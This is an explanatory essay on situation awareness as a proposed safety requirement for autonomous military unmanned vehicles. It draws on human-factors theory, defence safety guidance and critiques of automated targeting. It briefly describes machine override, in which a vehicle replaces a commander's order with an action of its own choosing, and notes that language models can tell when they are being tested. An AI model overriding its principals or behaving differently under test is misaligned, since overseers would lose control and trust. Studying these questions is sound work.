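# Situation awareness for autonomous military unmanned systems: what it means and why it is proposed as a safety requirement

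## What situation awareness is and why unmanned vehicles raise the question

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is around them, what it means for their task and what is likely to happen next. The term comes from human factors research, the study of how people perform when they operate machines. The concept has its longest history in aviation, where military aircrews recognised its value in the First World War. Researchers now also apply it to air traffic controllers, power plant operators and battlefield commanders.

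An unmanned system is a powered vehicle or device with no human operator aboard, together with its control station. Some researchers and safety engineers argue that a military vehicle of this kind needs a working picture of its own, good enough to settle when it should carry out an order, when it should refer back to its commander and when it should hold back. That picture is machine situation awareness, and the phrase implies no consciousness. (Researchers also speak of "situational awareness" in language models that can tell when someone is testing them, which is a different matter.)

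### Three levels on one road

The most widely used definition of situation awareness is Mica Endsley's. *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (Endsley, 1994) divides it into three levels. Level 1 is "perception of the elements in the environment" within some region of space and period of time. Level 2 is "comprehension of their meaning". Level 3 is "projection of their status in the near future".

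Suppose a commander orders an unmanned truck to take food and water to a forward post, along a road past a village where people may be crossing. Unmanned ground vehicles already do logistics work in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

At Level 1, the truck's sensors and software must register two people on the verge, a parked van and a line of stones across the carriageway, with the position and movement of each. They must also register the truck's own speed, load and brakes, since Endsley counts the state of one's own vehicle among the things a driver must perceive.

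Level 2 is understanding what those elements mean for the mission. Two people carrying jerrycans will probably cross if there is a water tap on the far side. The stones may be rubble, a barrier, or a warning that the road ahead is mined, and even perfect measurements of their size and position would not show which. Endsley observes that a novice may notice the same elements as an expert but be far worse at putting them together. A machine with excellent cameras could have the same problem.

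Level 3 means predicting where the two people will be in the few seconds the truck needs to reach them, and whether it can stop in time.

Endsley borrows an account of how such forecasts work from the psychologist John Holland and his colleagues. A function P sorts things in the world into the categories of an internal model, and a function T′ moves that model forward in time. The forecast for a later moment t2 is T′(P(world at t1)). People check it at t2 by comparing it with P(world at t2), and they refine both functions through many such comparisons. In the truck, P would classify a cluster of sensor returns as a pedestrian, and T′ would move that pedestrian towards the tap at walking pace. One function can fail even when the other works. If P classifies a crouching child as a post, the forecast will show the child staying still, however good T′ is.

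Because of this, Endsley treats confidence as part of awareness, with some doubt attached to P and some to T′. If three sources indicate an apple and one an orange, the internal model can hold an apple but mark it as uncertain. She adds that small shifts in the grounds for doubt can change the conclusion dramatically. For a machine, the important property is calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. If a truck's software reports 99 per cent confidence that the road is clear but is wrong one time in ten, the truck will not signal for help when it needs it.

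The definition leaves open which elements a vehicle must be aware of, over what area and how far ahead. A safety requirement that "the vehicle shall have situation awareness" is therefore meaningless until someone specifies them. Endsley holds that the relevant elements differ from system to system and that no single list is valid for all systems. The relevant area also changes with the task, from a few dozen metres at the crossing to many kilometres when the truck needs a detour.

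### Awareness, decision and luck

In Endsley's model, situation awareness is separate from decision-making but informs it. Her example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. The crew's rule was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. Endsley, following an earlier analysis by the psychologist Gary Klein, attributes the error to the crew's awareness of the situation, not to the rule. Confusing identification signals and a lack of direct information on the aircraft's changes in altitude led the crew to mistake the airliner for an attacker.

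A vehicle can also be aware of its situation and still act badly. The supply truck's software could detect the two people, classify them correctly and predict that they will step out, but the truck could still drive on because its designers gave too much weight to the delivery time. And a truck with mud over its camera could cross the village safely if the road happened to be empty. A safe arrival is therefore weak evidence of awareness, and a count of accidents alone is a poor test of it.

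Some researchers have doubted that situation awareness is anything more than good performance. Pew (1994), in *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness*, reports that John Flach compared the concept to the emperor's new clothes. The concept risks being circular. If the only sign that a pilot lost awareness is that the pilot crashed, then lost awareness does not explain the crash. Pew thinks nobody can define situation awareness apart from the demands of a particular task, but he looks for measures that separate it from overall performance on that task. Awareness may be easier to study in a machine than in a pilot, because engineers can log what the truck's software registered at each moment and compare the log with what was on the road, at least for the parts of the picture that the software stores in readable form.

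### What leaves with the crew

A driver in the cab hears the engine labour, feels the wheels slip and can brake at once. Similarly, Pew notes that a pilot busy with the glide path on a landing approach will still readily notice an unexpected change in engine noise. A remote operator gets only the information that designers chose to measure and transmit.

It is harder to replace a driver's ability to notice that an order no longer fits the situation. Suppose the commander chose the road at dawn, when it was empty, but by noon families fleeing the fighting are walking along it. The order does not mention them, but most drivers would stop and radio back, even without a written rule for the case.

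A radio link restores only part of this. If the picture reaches the operator half a second late and the brake command takes another half second to travel back, the truck, moving at 36 kilometres an hour, travels ten metres, plus whatever it covers while the operator reacts. Limited bandwidth narrows the view or reduces its detail, so the jerrycans (the clue that these people will cross) may be a smudge on the screen. In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande call the link a tether and the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. They write that electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it, after which most of these systems are "scrap". They are arguing for faster adoption of military autonomy and give no count of vehicles lost this way. Their account of the dependence still matters because they also write that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy aboard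 the vehicle.

Even with a perfect link, operators could lose track of the situation. Endsley warned that automation may increase the need for situation awareness, because operators who no longer work actively with the information are less likely to keep up with it and then struggle when they have to take over.

Designers usually prepare for a lost link with a fixed rule such as stop, carry on or go home. Each suits some situations and does harm in others. A truck that stops in the open may expose its cargo and block the vehicles behind it, one that carries on drives into the families with their carts, and one that turns for home may meet them again further back. The simplest argument for machine situation awareness is that choosing well among the three requires some picture of the surroundings, which must be held on board once the link is lost. A cheaper alternative is to send the truck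 only along closed roads, or to hold it to walking pace with a simple device that stops it at any obstacle. Perception may be enough under those limits, but the case for comprehension and projection grows with the speed of the vehicle and the disorder around it.

### The operator's awareness and the vehicle's

Much of the literature on "situation awareness for unmanned vehicles" is about the human operator. *Situation Awareness in the Control of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (Riley, Murphy and Endsley, 2006) lists what the operator must keep track of: where the vehicle is, what it is doing, how its activity serves the mission, what condition it is in and how the environment affects it. The paper cites a study of simulated urban search and rescue in which most problems with steering the robots came from operators' lack of this knowledge. That finding is a good reason to build better displays,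 but it does not show that the robots needed better situation awareness of their own.

In *A Decomposition of UAV-Related Situation Awareness* (2006), Drury, Riek and Rackliffe distinguish the operator's awareness from the aircraft's. They object that Endsley's definition assumes the human is the only intelligent party that needs information, when robots need it too. For one person with one unmanned aircraft, they list nine things the operator must understand, including the aircraft's position relative to terrain and other aircraft, the weather near it, its health, and the logic of its programming. They divide awareness this finely because an operator can understand the aircraft's height above the ground very well and still not know that it is about to hit another aircraft.

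For the aircraft, Drury and colleagues list only knowledge of the human's commands and of any limits humans have set in advance that "may require a modified course of action or command noncompliance", such as a programmed return to base. Their 2006 definition therefore already allowed for an aircraft not following a command. It does not include the aircraft's knowledge of its own surroundings, although they acknowledge in their introduction that robots need information about the environment. The proposed safety requirement would cover that knowledge.

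Endsley's remarks on human teams help show why an operator's awareness and a vehicle's awareness cannot replace each other. If two team members each need a piece of information, it is not enough for one to know it perfectly while the other does not know it at all. The same applies to a truck and its operator. The operator may have seen the families on the road clearly, but that knowledge cannot protect them if the link drops before the operator sends the stop command.

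### Words for autonomy and control

Autonomy, the degree to which a system pursues an assigned mission without further human input, is easy to confuse with awareness. A truck that follows a stored track with no sensors beyond satellite navigation has a lot of autonomy but hardly any awareness. Conversely, sensors and software may build a detailed picture of the situation on a truck that an operator steers by hand and that has almost no autonomy.

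People often describe autonomy by the human's place relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains these terms as US policy applies them to weapons, based on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, it can engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets after activation without further intervention.

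The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles such as the supply truck, so the terms describe its driving only by analogy. With a human in the loop, the truck would wait for an operator's approval at each crossing. With a human on the loop, it would proceed while an operator watched, ready to stop it. With a human out of the loop, it would drive the route with nobody watching. The level of human control can also differ between functions of the same vehicle, which might steer without supervision while a human approves every shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, says people "routinely" conflate the narrower categories. The directive's wording may soon change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June to update it, but no revised text appears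 to be public as of early December.

The clearest terms for the parties involved come from the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which is written for engineers and programme managers and also lists inadequate situational awareness as a possible cause of accidents. The commander, or "command entity" in the guide, is always a human. This person has authority over the system and can authorise someone or something to direct it, then withdraw or transfer that authorisation. Whoever or whatever holds the authorisation at a given moment is the control entity. It may be a person, whom the guide then calls an operator, or software, such as the truck's own driving program.

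Suppose the truck reaches the families on the road with its order still in force. It requests guidance if it stops, sends back an image and leaves the decision to a human. It refuses if it holds, aborts or goes to a safe state instead of carrying out the order. Machine override goes further than refusal, because the truck replaces the order with a different action that it selects, such as taking a mountain track to the same post. In manual override, by contrast, a human takes control from the system. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 already requires something like the first two responses, but it does not provide for machine override. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon that cannot keep an engagement within its commander's and operator's intentions must end it or get more input from the operator.

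The programmed return to base is a borderline case. The aircraft does something other than its last order, but it counts as refusal because humans chose the alternative beforehand.

The Department of Defense guide defines "safe state" in two ways. The main text defines it as a state that poses acceptable risk for the system's current mode and surroundings, so armed weapons can be safe in an engagement and unsafe in a depot. The glossary defines it as a state in which the system cannot harm humans or anything else. The first definition is more useful for a truck, and more demanding, because whether it is safe to stand still depends on where the truck has stopped and what is approaching from behind.

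## Conceptual studies of awareness in a machine

From the mid-2000s, a few researchers asked whether psychologists' account of awareness in pilots and drivers could also serve as a specification for machines. Their studies consist mostly of definitions and arguments. These can show whether the idea is coherent and what a requirement would have to contain, but they provide very little evidence that more aware vehicles are safer.

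### From human components to a vehicle's

*The inherent components of unmanned vehicle situation awareness* (Freedman and Adams, 2007) was the most direct attempt to identify the components of situation awareness that an unmanned vehicle would need. It applied a broad version of the human definition to unmanned vehicles and worked from the components of human awareness. Freedman and Adams called the result initial and meant it as groundwork for a full architecture. They hypothesized that vehicles with situation awareness would cope better with changing situations and work better with people. *Synthetic Cognitive Agent Situational Awareness Components* (Freedman and Adams, 2008) extended the approach to artificial agents generally.

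Endsley's three levels transfer well to machines because they describe what a vehicle has to work out without specifying how. Perception can mean a driver judging the distance to a pedestrian by eye or a truck measuring it with a laser. The truck has no equivalent of the fatigue and boredom that explain many human lapses. Background knowledge is harder to transfer. A driver who sees jerrycans thinks of water because of a lifetime of everyday experience, and designers have to give the truck a substitute through training data or hand-written rules.

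Forgetting is a weakness in humans but may be useful in a machine. In *Human-Inspired Forgetting for Robotic Systems*, Freedman (2010) argued that a robot that remembers everything takes longer to search its memory and is more likely to over-learn from it. Freedman proposed an algorithm, modelled on human forgetting, that removes expired, mistaken or unneeded data before the robot's other software uses them. Experiments in simulation and in the real world supported the approach. But the algorithm needs some way to judge which data matter. The truck can safely forget the position of a cart that left the road an hour ago, but not the line of stones it will meet again when it returns in the dark. Telling these apart requires some comprehension and projection, so forgetting can help a machine that already has situation awareness but cannot provide that awareness.

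### Hew's three scales

Patrick Hew wrote *The Generation of Situational Awareness within Autonomous Systems* (2006) for Australian defence staff who plan strategy and new equipment. He started from weapons already in service. The study concerned what future technology would add to a robot of the day, and Hew argued that this question is "meaningless" until someone says where the robot will work and what happens if it fails. He proposed three separate scales.

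Hew measures autonomy as the time between one reference to a human and the next. A word processor that asks before each replacement scores under five seconds. The Mars rovers average more than twenty minutes because a signal cannot reach Earth and return any sooner. A "replace all" command and a land mine both score infinity because neither refers back to a human. The Hubble Space Telescope scores more than an hour. When it meets an unknown and possibly dangerous condition, it enters a known safe mode and requests human help, as it did several times early in its operation. In the terms used for the truck, it went to a safe state and requested guidance, without needing to understand what was wrong.

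A system's awareness is the amount of information it uses about its surroundings, which is always less than the amount available. A mine uses one bit, because its pressure pad is either pressed or not. The German V-1 flying bomb of the Second World War used a few bytes, for a compass bearing and the distance counted by a small propeller. A Tomahawk cruise missile guided by GPS uses kilobytes of waypoints. Aegis, the American naval air defence system, uses megabytes of radar tracks from across a task force, and a missile that matches infrared images against a model of its target uses gigabytes.

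Situation, the third scale, is mainly the severity of the consequences when the system acts.

A machine can be highly autonomous with very little awareness. A mine, for example, has unlimited autonomy and a single bit of awareness. Hew compares the mine with Aegis, each at two dates. Engineers often assume instead that awareness and autonomy rise together. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Making Unmanned Ground Vehicles Operate More Autonomously* puts remote control with no machine awareness at one end of a range and full autonomy with "highly developed" awareness at the other.

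| System and date | Autonomy | Awareness | Situation | Sufficient, according to Hew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine, 1917 | Unlimited once armed | 1 bit | First World War, open terrain | Yes |
| Land mine, 1997 | Unlimited once armed | 1 bit | Conventional forces of states in the Ottawa Convention | No |
| Aegis, 1984 | Unlimited in its "Auto Special" mode | Megabytes | Mass bomber raids over open ocean | Yes, though untested in combat |
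| Aegis, 2004 | Unlimited in its "Auto Special" mode | Megabytes | Coastal fighting and peacekeeping | No |

Each system has the same autonomy and awareness in both of its rows, but the verdict differs. Aegis moved from an ocean where a fast incoming aircraft was probably a bomber to a coast crowded with civilian flights. The verdict on the mine changed largely because governments became less willing to accept it. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines for the states that joined it, though Hew notes that other actors may not feel so restricted. On his account, whether a system's awareness is sufficient is therefore partly a political judgement, so engineers cannot determine it from the hardware alone.

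The evidence behind the four verdicts is uneven. In 1984, the date of one verdict, nobody had tried the automatic mode in combat. For the 2004 verdict, Hew cites the Vincennes incident, in which the crew, not the automatic mode, decided to fire. One can reasonably infer that software working from the same tracks could make the same mistake, but the incident does not demonstrate it.

Bytes are also a crude measure of awareness, because they measure how much data a system takes in but not whether it comprehends the data or projects anything from them. A missile may match a building perfectly against gigabytes of imagery and still have no information about who is inside. By contrast, one more bit that reliably separated soldiers from children would greatly improve a land mine's awareness. Time between references has a similar weakness, because operating alone for twenty minutes is much easier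 on an empty plain than in a market town. Hew writes that an assessment must consider the complexity of the environment as well as the consequences, but he gives no scale for complexity.

Some of his forecasts are out of date. He thought that ordinary progress in conventional computing would not let robots build maps as they move through complicated terrain, and that they would need a heuristic insight or perhaps DNA or quantum computers. Robots now routinely do this on conventional computers. The comparison of the mine with Aegis does not depend on those forecasts, and it implies that a specification cannot set one level of awareness for the supply truck that suits every mission. A truck that is aware enough for a closed desert road may not be aware enough for the village, so somebody has to reassess it when the mission changes.

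### A sensor wired to a weapon

Hew argues that any weapon that fires without reference to a human is technologically equivalent to a pressure mine. He imagines an acoustic sensor that detects sniper fire, and a person who listens to it and operates a rifle by remote control. That person has to decide under rules of engagement, as any soldier would. If the person is removed and the sensor's report fires the rifle directly, Hew considers the result a land mine that is "merely more aware".

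He answers the objection that mines are indiscriminate and the rifle is not by treating "indiscriminate" as a point on the scale of awareness. The hard part of the design is then discrimination, since automatic firing has existed for as long as the mine. The rifle must distinguish a sniper's shot from a friendly soldier's return fire, and better sound detection alone may not be enough.

An armed vehicle is equivalent to a mine in its trigger, but less so in the rest of the system. Unlike a mine, which stays where a soldier put it and harms whoever comes to it, the vehicle can travel to people who had no reason to expect it. But a commander may be able to recall or reprogram the vehicle after launch, and Hew treats that possibility as a major influence on design.

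The comparison also lets him draw on two treaties. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907, on naval contact mines, forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control, and requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. The Ottawa Convention bans devices designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Hew expects the Hague approach to last longer because it addresses consequences, whereas the Ottawa wording could block a future weapon that discriminates well. He does not raise the counterargument that an inspector can find out fairly easily whether a device explodes when a person comes near, but would struggle to establish that its discrimination is good enough.

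The Hague rule for anchored mines is a very early safety requirement for machine awareness. The mine must respond to one fact about its own condition, that its mooring has broken, by making itself safe without human contact. One bit of information is enough because the correct response to a broken mooring is always the same, whereas the correct response to a truck among refugees is not.

### A definition that a machine can test against itself

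Roboticists were slow to take up the concept. Bavle, Sanchez-Lopez and colleagues (2023) wrote that robotics had still not considered situational awareness as a whole and had concentrated on separate parts such as sensing, sensor fusion and mapping. One obstacle was that definitions of human situation awareness were too loose to program. Dahn, Fuchs and Gross tried to solve this problem in *Situation Awareness for Autonomous Agents* (2018) with a set of linked definitions.

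One definition of situation awareness starts with an *aspect*, a logical statement about part of the environment at one moment, such as "a person is walking towards the tap". The *representation* is the set of aspects an agent is aware of. A *goal* is a set of aspects the agent wants to bring about. An aspect is *relevant* if including it in the agent's decision process would change the resulting plan, its quality or the agent's confidence in it. The *situation* is the set of relevant aspects for a given goal, and it *evolves* when at least one of them changes. An agent is situation-aware if it can build a representation containing every relevant aspect before the situation evolves.

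On this account, the colour of the jerrycans is irrelevant to the truck, but their presence is relevant if it makes people more likely to cross, because the truck should then drive more slowly. The truck must also recognise the crossing in time, so it is not situation-aware if it does so correctly but one second after the people step out.

Dahn and colleagues treat awareness as all or nothing and reject statements such as "90 per cent situation-aware", because missing a single relevant aspect can ruin a plan. Their view is compatible with Hew's continuous scale, which measures how much information a system uses. The binary judgement concerns whether that information is enough for one goal at one moment, which is close to what Hew means by sufficient. A safety case must include how often the system is aware, because a truck may be aware at 999 crossings and not at the next.

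An agent can sometimes find out that it lacks situation awareness, but it can never establish that it has it, because its representation may always be missing a relevant aspect. Dahn and colleagues propose detecting this lack by measuring surprise. At time t−1 the agent makes a forecast, F, of the relevant aspects for time t. If F is a subset of R, the complete representation at time t, every relevant thing the agent forecast came true, and the agent counts as having been aware at t−1. If any part of F is absent from R, the agent was surprised, and it can slow down, gather more information or revise its model.

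In the earlier example, the truck's software classified a child as a post, so it forecasts that the object will be in the same spot one second later. When the object moves, the forecast fails, which is a reason for the truck to brake even though its software has not yet recognised a child. A failed forecast could be a useful trigger for a request for guidance, and detecting one requires neither an expert watching the truck nor a list of every possible hazard.

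The test also cannot detect that an aspect is missing from the representation, as Dahn and colleagues acknowledge. The missing aspect is absent from the forecast too, so it causes no surprise. If a parked van hides a second child, the truck's forecasts can keep coming true until the child runs out. Taken literally, the test would always pass a truck that forecast nothing, because the empty set is a subset of any set. A real truck's measurements are never exact, so designers would also have to set a tolerance. If it is too tight, the truck stops constantly, and if it is too loose, the child can move some way before the software reacts.

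Tying relevance to the agent's own goal and decision process creates a further difficulty. Suppose the designers gave the truck only the goal of arriving on time, and its planner treated people as something it could drive through, like tall grass. No fact about pedestrians would change its plan, so none would be relevant, and the truck could count as situation-aware while it drove into them. The definition can support safety only if the goal already includes the safety of bystanders.

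In a small demonstration, a robot arm and a person worked through an abstract task by pressing large coloured buttons, each of which stood for an action such as tightening a screw. Some shortcuts were open only to the person. The software at first predicted only the robot's own moves, so the person's first shortcut surprised it. It then searched a pool of rules the researchers had written in advance and chose one that explained the shortcut. After that, it could allow for that shortcut. The demonstration shows that surprise can trigger learning, but not that a robot could explain an event outside the pool, as the truck would need to do on the road.

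Dahn and colleagues also object to earlier proposals that leave the real work of becoming aware to the designer. One example is a 2009 report in which Freedman and Adams suggested that robots fill gaps in their picture of a situation with commonsense default assumptions. Dahn and colleagues argue that these defaults would help a robot with tasks similar to those it can already do, but would not show how it acquires awareness in the first place. Defaults can also be dangerous in war, because a robot that assumes the road beyond a bend is like the road before it could drive onto mines.

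### Who decides what counts as a threat

Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University disputes the assumption, shared by the studies discussed so far, that there is a situation out there and that a better machine will capture more of it. *Situational Awareness* (Suchman, 2015) examines how US military thinking about remotely controlled weapons connects the safety of "our" bodies with efforts to keep distant wars from coming too close to home. Her *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* applies the critique to automated targeting, particularly Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to detect and classify objects in drone video.

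Her main criticism is that claims of accuracy conflate whether a weapon hits the target its operators designated with whether that target was legitimate. Better sensors and guidance improve the weapon's aim but may do nothing to ensure that the target is legitimate. She argues that in US counterterrorism operations, where the enemy wore no uniform, officials relied heavily on ethnic and behavioural profiling. Association with a category of suspect people could be enough to make someone a target, without evidence of a planned attack.

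In Endsley's terms, the problem is in the function P, which sorts the world into categories. Software can apply the category "threat" consistently even when the category itself is wrong. Suchman goes further and denies that observers stand outside the situation they describe. She cites a 2010 strike in the Uruzgan district of Afghanistan that killed 23 unarmed Afghans. The security scholar Lauren Wilcox, whom she also cites, concludes that sharper vision is unlikely to prevent such mistakes when the watchers already feel that the bodies on the screen are dangerous. Suchman also draws on an account by Jon Lindsay, who served with a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and found that the unit's targeting process reinforced its existing view of the world and its preference for direct action.

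This is a serious problem for any armed system that is supposed to recognise enemies. It matters much less for the supply truck, because people can agree that a child is on the road without agreeing on what makes someone an enemy. Her evidence also comes from human analysts and crews, so it does not establish her prediction that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" such operations. A machine that held fire unless it detected a narrowly defined hostile act might be more restrained than a frightened crew. But people would still have to write the definition, and a test of the machine's awareness would check its answers against it.

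In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied US defence research solicitations from 2007 to 2023 and described a recurring "one small problem" caveat, in which officials affirm progress and then cite an outstanding problem as grounds for more investment. Machine situation awareness could easily be cited in the same way. A requirement for it should be called a safety requirement only if a vehicle can fail it and be kept out of service as a result.

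### Whether a machine can share a situation

In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) accept that a machine may gather and process information, but doubt that it can share awareness with the people on its team. They argue that Endsley's model mainly describes individuals and does not explain how one member's awareness becomes the team's.

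Situations theory separates reality from an agent's *domain of awareness*, which is an abstraction from reality, and from the agent's *perspective*, which is what the agent understands within that domain. Seeking new information shortens what the theory treats as the distance between reality and the domain of awareness, and processing information already in hand shortens the distance between that domain and the agent's perspective. Humr and colleagues add a domain of counterfactuals, things that might have happened or might yet happen, which agents use to test their models before they act. Two teammates can receive identical data and still differ in perspective. For example, the truck's software and its operator may both register people on the road, but only the operator may understand that the village is emptying.

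Their three-part case against machines begins with the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which states that a system needs at least as many kinds of response as its environment has kinds of disturbance. An autonomous vehicle has few sensors and few actions, and its human teammates may not know what it can detect. The warning is sound, but designers can reduce the mismatch between vehicle and environment by adding sensors and responses or by simplifying the environment, since a closed road, for example, presents fewer kinds of disturbance. Hew noted that robot designers usually simplify the environment.

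Humr and colleagues also hold that machines cannot reason about counterfactuals. They place computers on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, where a system observes patterns but cannot work out what would follow if it acted differently. This is out of date, because route planners routinely simulate several manoeuvres before choosing one and current language models work through what-if questions at length, although both can still be wrong on an unfamiliar street. The paper's examples also do not require such reasoning. In one, a drone that always took off from the same spot wore divots in the runway until it could not move. In the other, autonomous mining trucks cut ever deeper tracks by repeating their routes, and engineers solved the problem by programming them to vary their paths.

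The last part concerns *algedonic* feedback, the cybernetic term for signals of pain or pleasure. Humr and colleagues conclude that a soldier under fire and a machine cannot truly share a situation, because only the soldier has something to lose. A designer can put a heavy penalty on damage or casualties, but they would not accept this as equivalent. They are right under their own definition of sharing, which requires equal risks as well as equal comprehension and goals. Their paper is conceptual, so it cannot settle the empirical question of whether a team needs that kind of sharing to work safely. They cite other researchers' view that most pilots would not go on a dangerous mission with an autonomous wingman. That is evidence about trust, and it would matter even if the wingman's awareness of the battle were excellent.

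### The functional reply

An engineer can answer that a vehicle does not have to feel or understand its situation as a person does, so long as it does the same job. Current military writing already takes this view. *Current and Future Challenges in Augmenting Situational Awareness for Remote Autonomous Systems* (Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, defines situational awareness as a system's ability to perceive and understand the status of its operating environments. The paper describes it as a chain of data collection, transmission, processing and decision-making, with no reference to experience.

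*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a study from civil air traffic control, gives the fullest version, with ten requirements for "artificial situation awareness" in systems built on language models. Hildebrandt states that the term does not imply phenomenal awareness. Three requirements follow Endsley's levels. Others cover memory of past events, records that an investigator can audit, a running estimate of the human operator's workload, and agreement among the system's parts. Two bear directly on whether a vehicle should act, ask or hold back. "Governed activation" means explicit rules for moving from assessment to action, based on how severe the situation is, how much time is left, whether the action is reversible, who holds authority and how confident the system is. "Self-monitoring" means checking that confidence and recognising situations beyond the system's competence.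 When self-monitoring detects a problem, the system must tell the operator and behave more cautiously.

This addresses much of what Humr and colleagues say, because a tester can check each requirement without deciding whether a machine can have a stake in anything. It is also better than simply requiring awareness, because a vehicle could meet some of the requirements and visibly fail others.

Hildebrandt's ten requirements leave the hardest questions open, and he acknowledges some of these. He has not validated the requirements, and he rates self-monitoring the most difficult. To check a system's confidence, engineers need to know the true state of the world, and on a battlefield, unlike in a simulation, they mostly do not. Having several software agents check one another helps less than it seems to if they all run on the same underlying model, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.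 The surprise test has the same blind spot. The requirements also do not answer Suchman's objection, because a system can satisfy all ten while using a category of "threat" that nobody should have given it.

Hildebrandt's design is only advisory. At most, it prepares an action for an air traffic controller to confirm, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Jagarlamudi and colleagues likewise leave final authority and accountability with the human commander. Both arrangements depend on being able to reach the human. When the truck's link fails among the refugees, no one can confirm an action. A functional definition of awareness specifies what picture of the situation the truck should have at that moment, but not what the truck may do with it.

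## The case made in military safety guidance

Safety engineers start by listing the ways a machine could hurt someone. They trace each one to its causes, then change either the design or the way people use the machine. They can list missing situation awareness as a cause without first settling whether a machine can share awareness of a situation with a soldier.

### How a missing crew becomes a hazard

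The US military calls this method system safety, and its standard MIL-STD-882 sets out how programmes practise it. A *mishap* is an unintended event that causes death, injury or damage. A *hazard* is a condition that must exist before the mishap can happen, and a *causal factor* is whatever brings that condition about. If the supply truck hits a villager, that is the mishap. The hazard is a truck moving fast towards a person with nothing to stop it. The causal factor might be mud on the camera, software that misclassifies a child as a post, or an operator who is watching the wrong screen.

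Engineers rate each hazard by the likelihood and severity of the resulting mishap, then look for a *mitigation*, a measure that lowers either one. MIL-STD-882 ranks the types of mitigation, and a 2021 Department of Defense guide summarises the ranking. The best option is a design without the hazard, followed by a design that reduces it, then safety devices, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. For the truck, these might be, in the same order, delivery by air, a lower top speed, an automatic brake, a horn, and a notice telling villagers to keep off the road. A responsible official has to accept any remaining risk.

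A driver is not included in this ranking but serves much the same purpose. According to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), a human operator may be the final safeguard against a mishap in a crewed system. In one example, a gun mount has a mechanical safety that the operator of a crewed vehicle can easily check. On an unmanned vehicle, nobody is there to check it, so a safety feature is lost even though the mount is identical. In another example, a weapon continues toward a target that is no longer hostile, a change that a human might have noticed in time.

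Neither guide sets out the case for awareness in steps. Put together from the two, it runs roughly like this:

1. A programme must reduce every risk it identifies to a level that a responsible authority accepts.
2. In a crewed vehicle, the crew's awareness prevents some mishaps, including some that no designer foresaw.
3. Taking the crew away removes that protection, and a radio link restores only part of it.
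4. Whoever or whatever controls the vehicle can make up the loss only with adequate information about the situation and the ability to interpret it.
5. Some of the time, software on board will be in control, or the human controller will be out of reach.
6. During that time, the vehicle itself needs adequate awareness of its situation.

It is hard to dispute that removing the crew removes a protection, but information is probably not the only thing that can replace it, because a fence might also work.

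### Eighty experts, thirty precepts

In *Safety of Unmanned Systems*, the Navy safety official Michael Demmick traces the 2007 guide to a project on ground robots. The Pentagon's coordinator for ground robotics asked the Navy for common safety guidance in fiscal year 2005, and a Pentagon task force then widened the work to aircraft and vessels. About 80 people from government, industry and universities divided into six workgroups, which met at three workshops between March and June 2006.

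One of the six groups dealt with situational awareness. Its 15 members included engineers from Boeing and the robot makers iRobot and Foster-Miller, and Julie Adams of Vanderbilt University, who wrote the studies with Freedman on what an unmanned vehicle's awareness would consist of. The guidance and those studies are therefore not fully independent support for the idea.

The workgroups produced 30 *safety precepts*, general objectives that guide a design without dictating it. Six are for programme managers, five are for the people who operate the vehicle, and 19 are for its designers. In July 2007 the under secretary responsible for acquisition sent the guide to the heads of the armed services with a strong endorsement, and told reviewers to pay special attention to the precepts when reviewing one class of major programme.

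All of this records expert judgement rather than measured risk reduction. Neither guide compares the accident rate of vehicles built to the precepts with that of other vehicles, so neither can show how much safer a more aware vehicle would be. In 2007 the Department of Defense left each programme to verify the risk reductions it claimed. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a British professional network, acknowledged that its working group had developed its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* mainly from theory, and that nobody had yet applied them across a whole autonomous system. The more recent British *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), is also general rather than specifically military.

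Expert judgement still has some value, particularly when the experts have seen accidents. But experts are better at identifying what can go wrong than at estimating how often it will.

### A cause of accidents, and a claim about quantity

In the 2007 guide, "loss of, or inadequate, situational awareness" is one of 18 typical safety concerns, in the company of enemy jamming, battle damage and mistaken identification of targets. The nine "top-level mishaps" form a separate list of outcomes:

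- unintended or abnormal movement
- inadvertent firing or release of weapons
- firing on unintended targets
- damage to the vehicle from its own weapons
- injury to people
- damage to equipment
- damage to the environment
- loss of the vehicle
- collision

Inadequate awareness can contribute to several of the nine, but is not one of them because it harms nobody until the vehicle moves, fires or fails to stop. The Department of Defense singled out collisions, manoeuvring near people, and knowing whether a weapon is ready to fire. The department did not weight the items in its lists, so they cannot show whether poor awareness causes more harm than, say, faulty wiring.

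The guide also claims that a vehicle without direct human control must gather "an exponential increase in awareness information" to send to its controller or use on board. An accompanying chart plots awareness against four modes of control: remote control, teleoperation, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous.

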